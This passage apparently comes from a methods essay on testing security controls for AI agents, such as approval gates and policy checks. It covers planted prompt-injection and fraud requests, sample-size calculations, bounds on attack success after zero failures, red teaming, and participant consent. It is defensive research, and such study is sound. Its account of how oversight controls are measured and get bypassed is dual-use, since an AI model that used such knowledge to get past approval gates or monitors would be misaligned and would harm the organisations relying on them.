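Workarounds are easy to miss. Employees might click "always allow", split a payment, or paste an invoice into a private chatbot that the company doesn't monitor. Researchers could look for workarounds in logs, then ask staff about them in confidence. Researchers also need to trace what the agent does after each refusal.

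A study should show that the controls don't reduce the share of tasks completed successfully by more than an agreed amount. Aljumaily and colleagues allowed a loss of ten percentage points. If about 90% of tasks normally succeed, showing that the loss is smaller than ten points takes about 140 independent tasks per group. A company that can accept a loss of only two points would need about 3,500 tasks per group.

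### How many reviewers a study needs

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a better approval screen raises the catch rate from 13.6%, the figure from the tester study, to 25%. Groups 1 and 2 have no approval gate, so they would randomly give half of the reviewers in groups 3 and 4 the ordinary prompt and half the new screen. If each reviewer gets one planted request, the number needed for each screen is

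n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.136 and p₂ is 0.25. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is about 185 reviewers per screen, or 370 in all.

That is far more people than a typical SOC employs. Sending each reviewer several planted requests reduces the number, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Someone who always clicks "approve" provides little new information on the tenth request. If ρ measures this resemblance, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones, and each reviewer gets m planted requests, the study needs

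n · [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

reviewers per screen:

| Planted requests per reviewer | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 6 (one a month) | 39 | 62 | 108 |
| 24 (four a month) | 17 | 44 | 97 |

With ρ at 0.5, increasing the number of planted requests from 6 to 24 reduces the number of reviewers needed per screen by only 11, and the extra requests make people more likely to notice the test. A pilot study would have to estimate ρ. In any case, seventeen reviewers would be too few to represent different kinds of workplace.

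Comparing whole teams takes more people than comparing individual reviewers. If each team has ten reviewers whose decisions are slightly similar (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the number needed per group rises from 185 to about 270, or 27 teams. Few organisations have that many similar teams, so several would have to run the study together.

Studies need far fewer reviewers to detect larger improvements. About 22 reviewers per screen, with one planted request each, would be enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%. A 50% catch rate may be the more useful target, because a reviewer who catches 25% of dangerous requests still approves three in four.

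### What zero successful attacks would prove

A study of the complete design might end without a single successful attack. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

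p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

In the evaluation of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each attempted ten times, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The upper limit this puts on the success rate depends on how many attempts count as independent. If all 720 do, the limit is about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario always turn out alike, only the 72 scenarios count, and the limit is the 4% already mentioned.

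The truth probably lies between the two. The earlier formula can estimate the number of independent attempts that 720 are worth:

720 / (1 + 9ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, this is about 131, and the limit is about 2.3%.

Repeating the same scenario would barely help if its outcomes are alike. To show that the rate is below 1%, a study would need about 300 different scenarios without a successful attack. A field study with 50 different planted attacks could show only that the rate is below about 6%, even if none succeeded.

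The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. The researchers should therefore give red teamers a full description of the design and a fixed number of days to defeat it, and report the red teamers' results separately from those for the planted attacks. Thurner and colleagues' sample shows that some SOCs already employ red teamers.

### Consent, pressure and money

Reviewers who know exactly when an attack is coming will catch it, so the study needs some deception. The researchers could tell staff that simulated attacks will occur in the next six months, without saying when or what they look like. This warning alone may make staff more careful, which would raise the measured catch rate above normal.

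Afterwards, the researchers owe participants an explanation and the chance to withdraw their data. Telling a clerk immediately that they approved a simulated fraud would train them and change the rest of the results, but if the researchers wait six months, the clerk may feel tricked. One solution is for the researchers to explain everything at the end of the study and to say in the consent form that they will do so.

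Employees may also find it hard to refuse to take part. A manager who wants the study to succeed can pressure them unintentionally, and a list of people who approved fraudulent payments could damage careers. Banstola and colleagues made participation voluntary and withheld the assistant's logs from the SOC's employees and managers. Participants in a study with planted attacks need at least this much protection. The researchers should collect consent themselves, not tell managers who declined, and give the company only group results. The employer should agree in writing not to discipline anyone for how they handle a planted request.

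Test data should be artificial wherever possible. Banstola and colleagues worked with real alerts, so they ran their models inside the organisation's network and couldn't publish the tickets or the assistant's code. Invented suppliers and invoices would let other researchers repeat part of the work. Researchers also have to keep their raw records. Aljumaily and colleagues didn't keep the log from one early test and had to reconstruct the counts from printed percentages.

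Companies that sell agents or security products are likely to pay for such studies, since they have the money and the data. Anthropic funded both the tester study and the evaluation of the 72 scenarios. A company can choose which studies to publish, although its funding doesn't make a result false. The contract should let an independent team hold the data and publish whatever it finds. The team should register its measures and planned analysis before the first planted attack.

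Registration also lets readers see where a study departed from its plan. Aljumaily and colleagues planned 104 harmless runs per defence but completed 78, and they reported the shortfall, so readers know that the study's estimates of completed work are less precise than intended.

### Results that would count against the combined design

The researchers should also write down in advance which results would count as failure:

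- Severe attacks succeed as often in group 3 as in group 2. Approval then adds no protection over leaving the risky actions to staff.
- Reviewers reject honest requests about as often as dangerous ones, which would mean they are guessing.
- The advantage of groups 3 and 4 disappears by the fourth month.
- Completed tasks fall by more than the agreed amount, or staff move risky work to tools outside the company's control.
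- Red teamers who know the design succeed as often against group 4 as against group 1.

Some failures would concern only one part of the design. If group 2 did as well as group 4 on every measure, the company could keep the policy checks and drop the approval gate. If approval worked for new account numbers but not for shell commands, the company could keep the gate only for new account numbers.

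A small study that finds no difference would be weak evidence that the design doesn't help. With 20 reviewers per screen and one planted request each, a study would usually miss a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 25%. To count against the design, a study has to be large enough to rule out an improvement that the company would have considered worth the cost.
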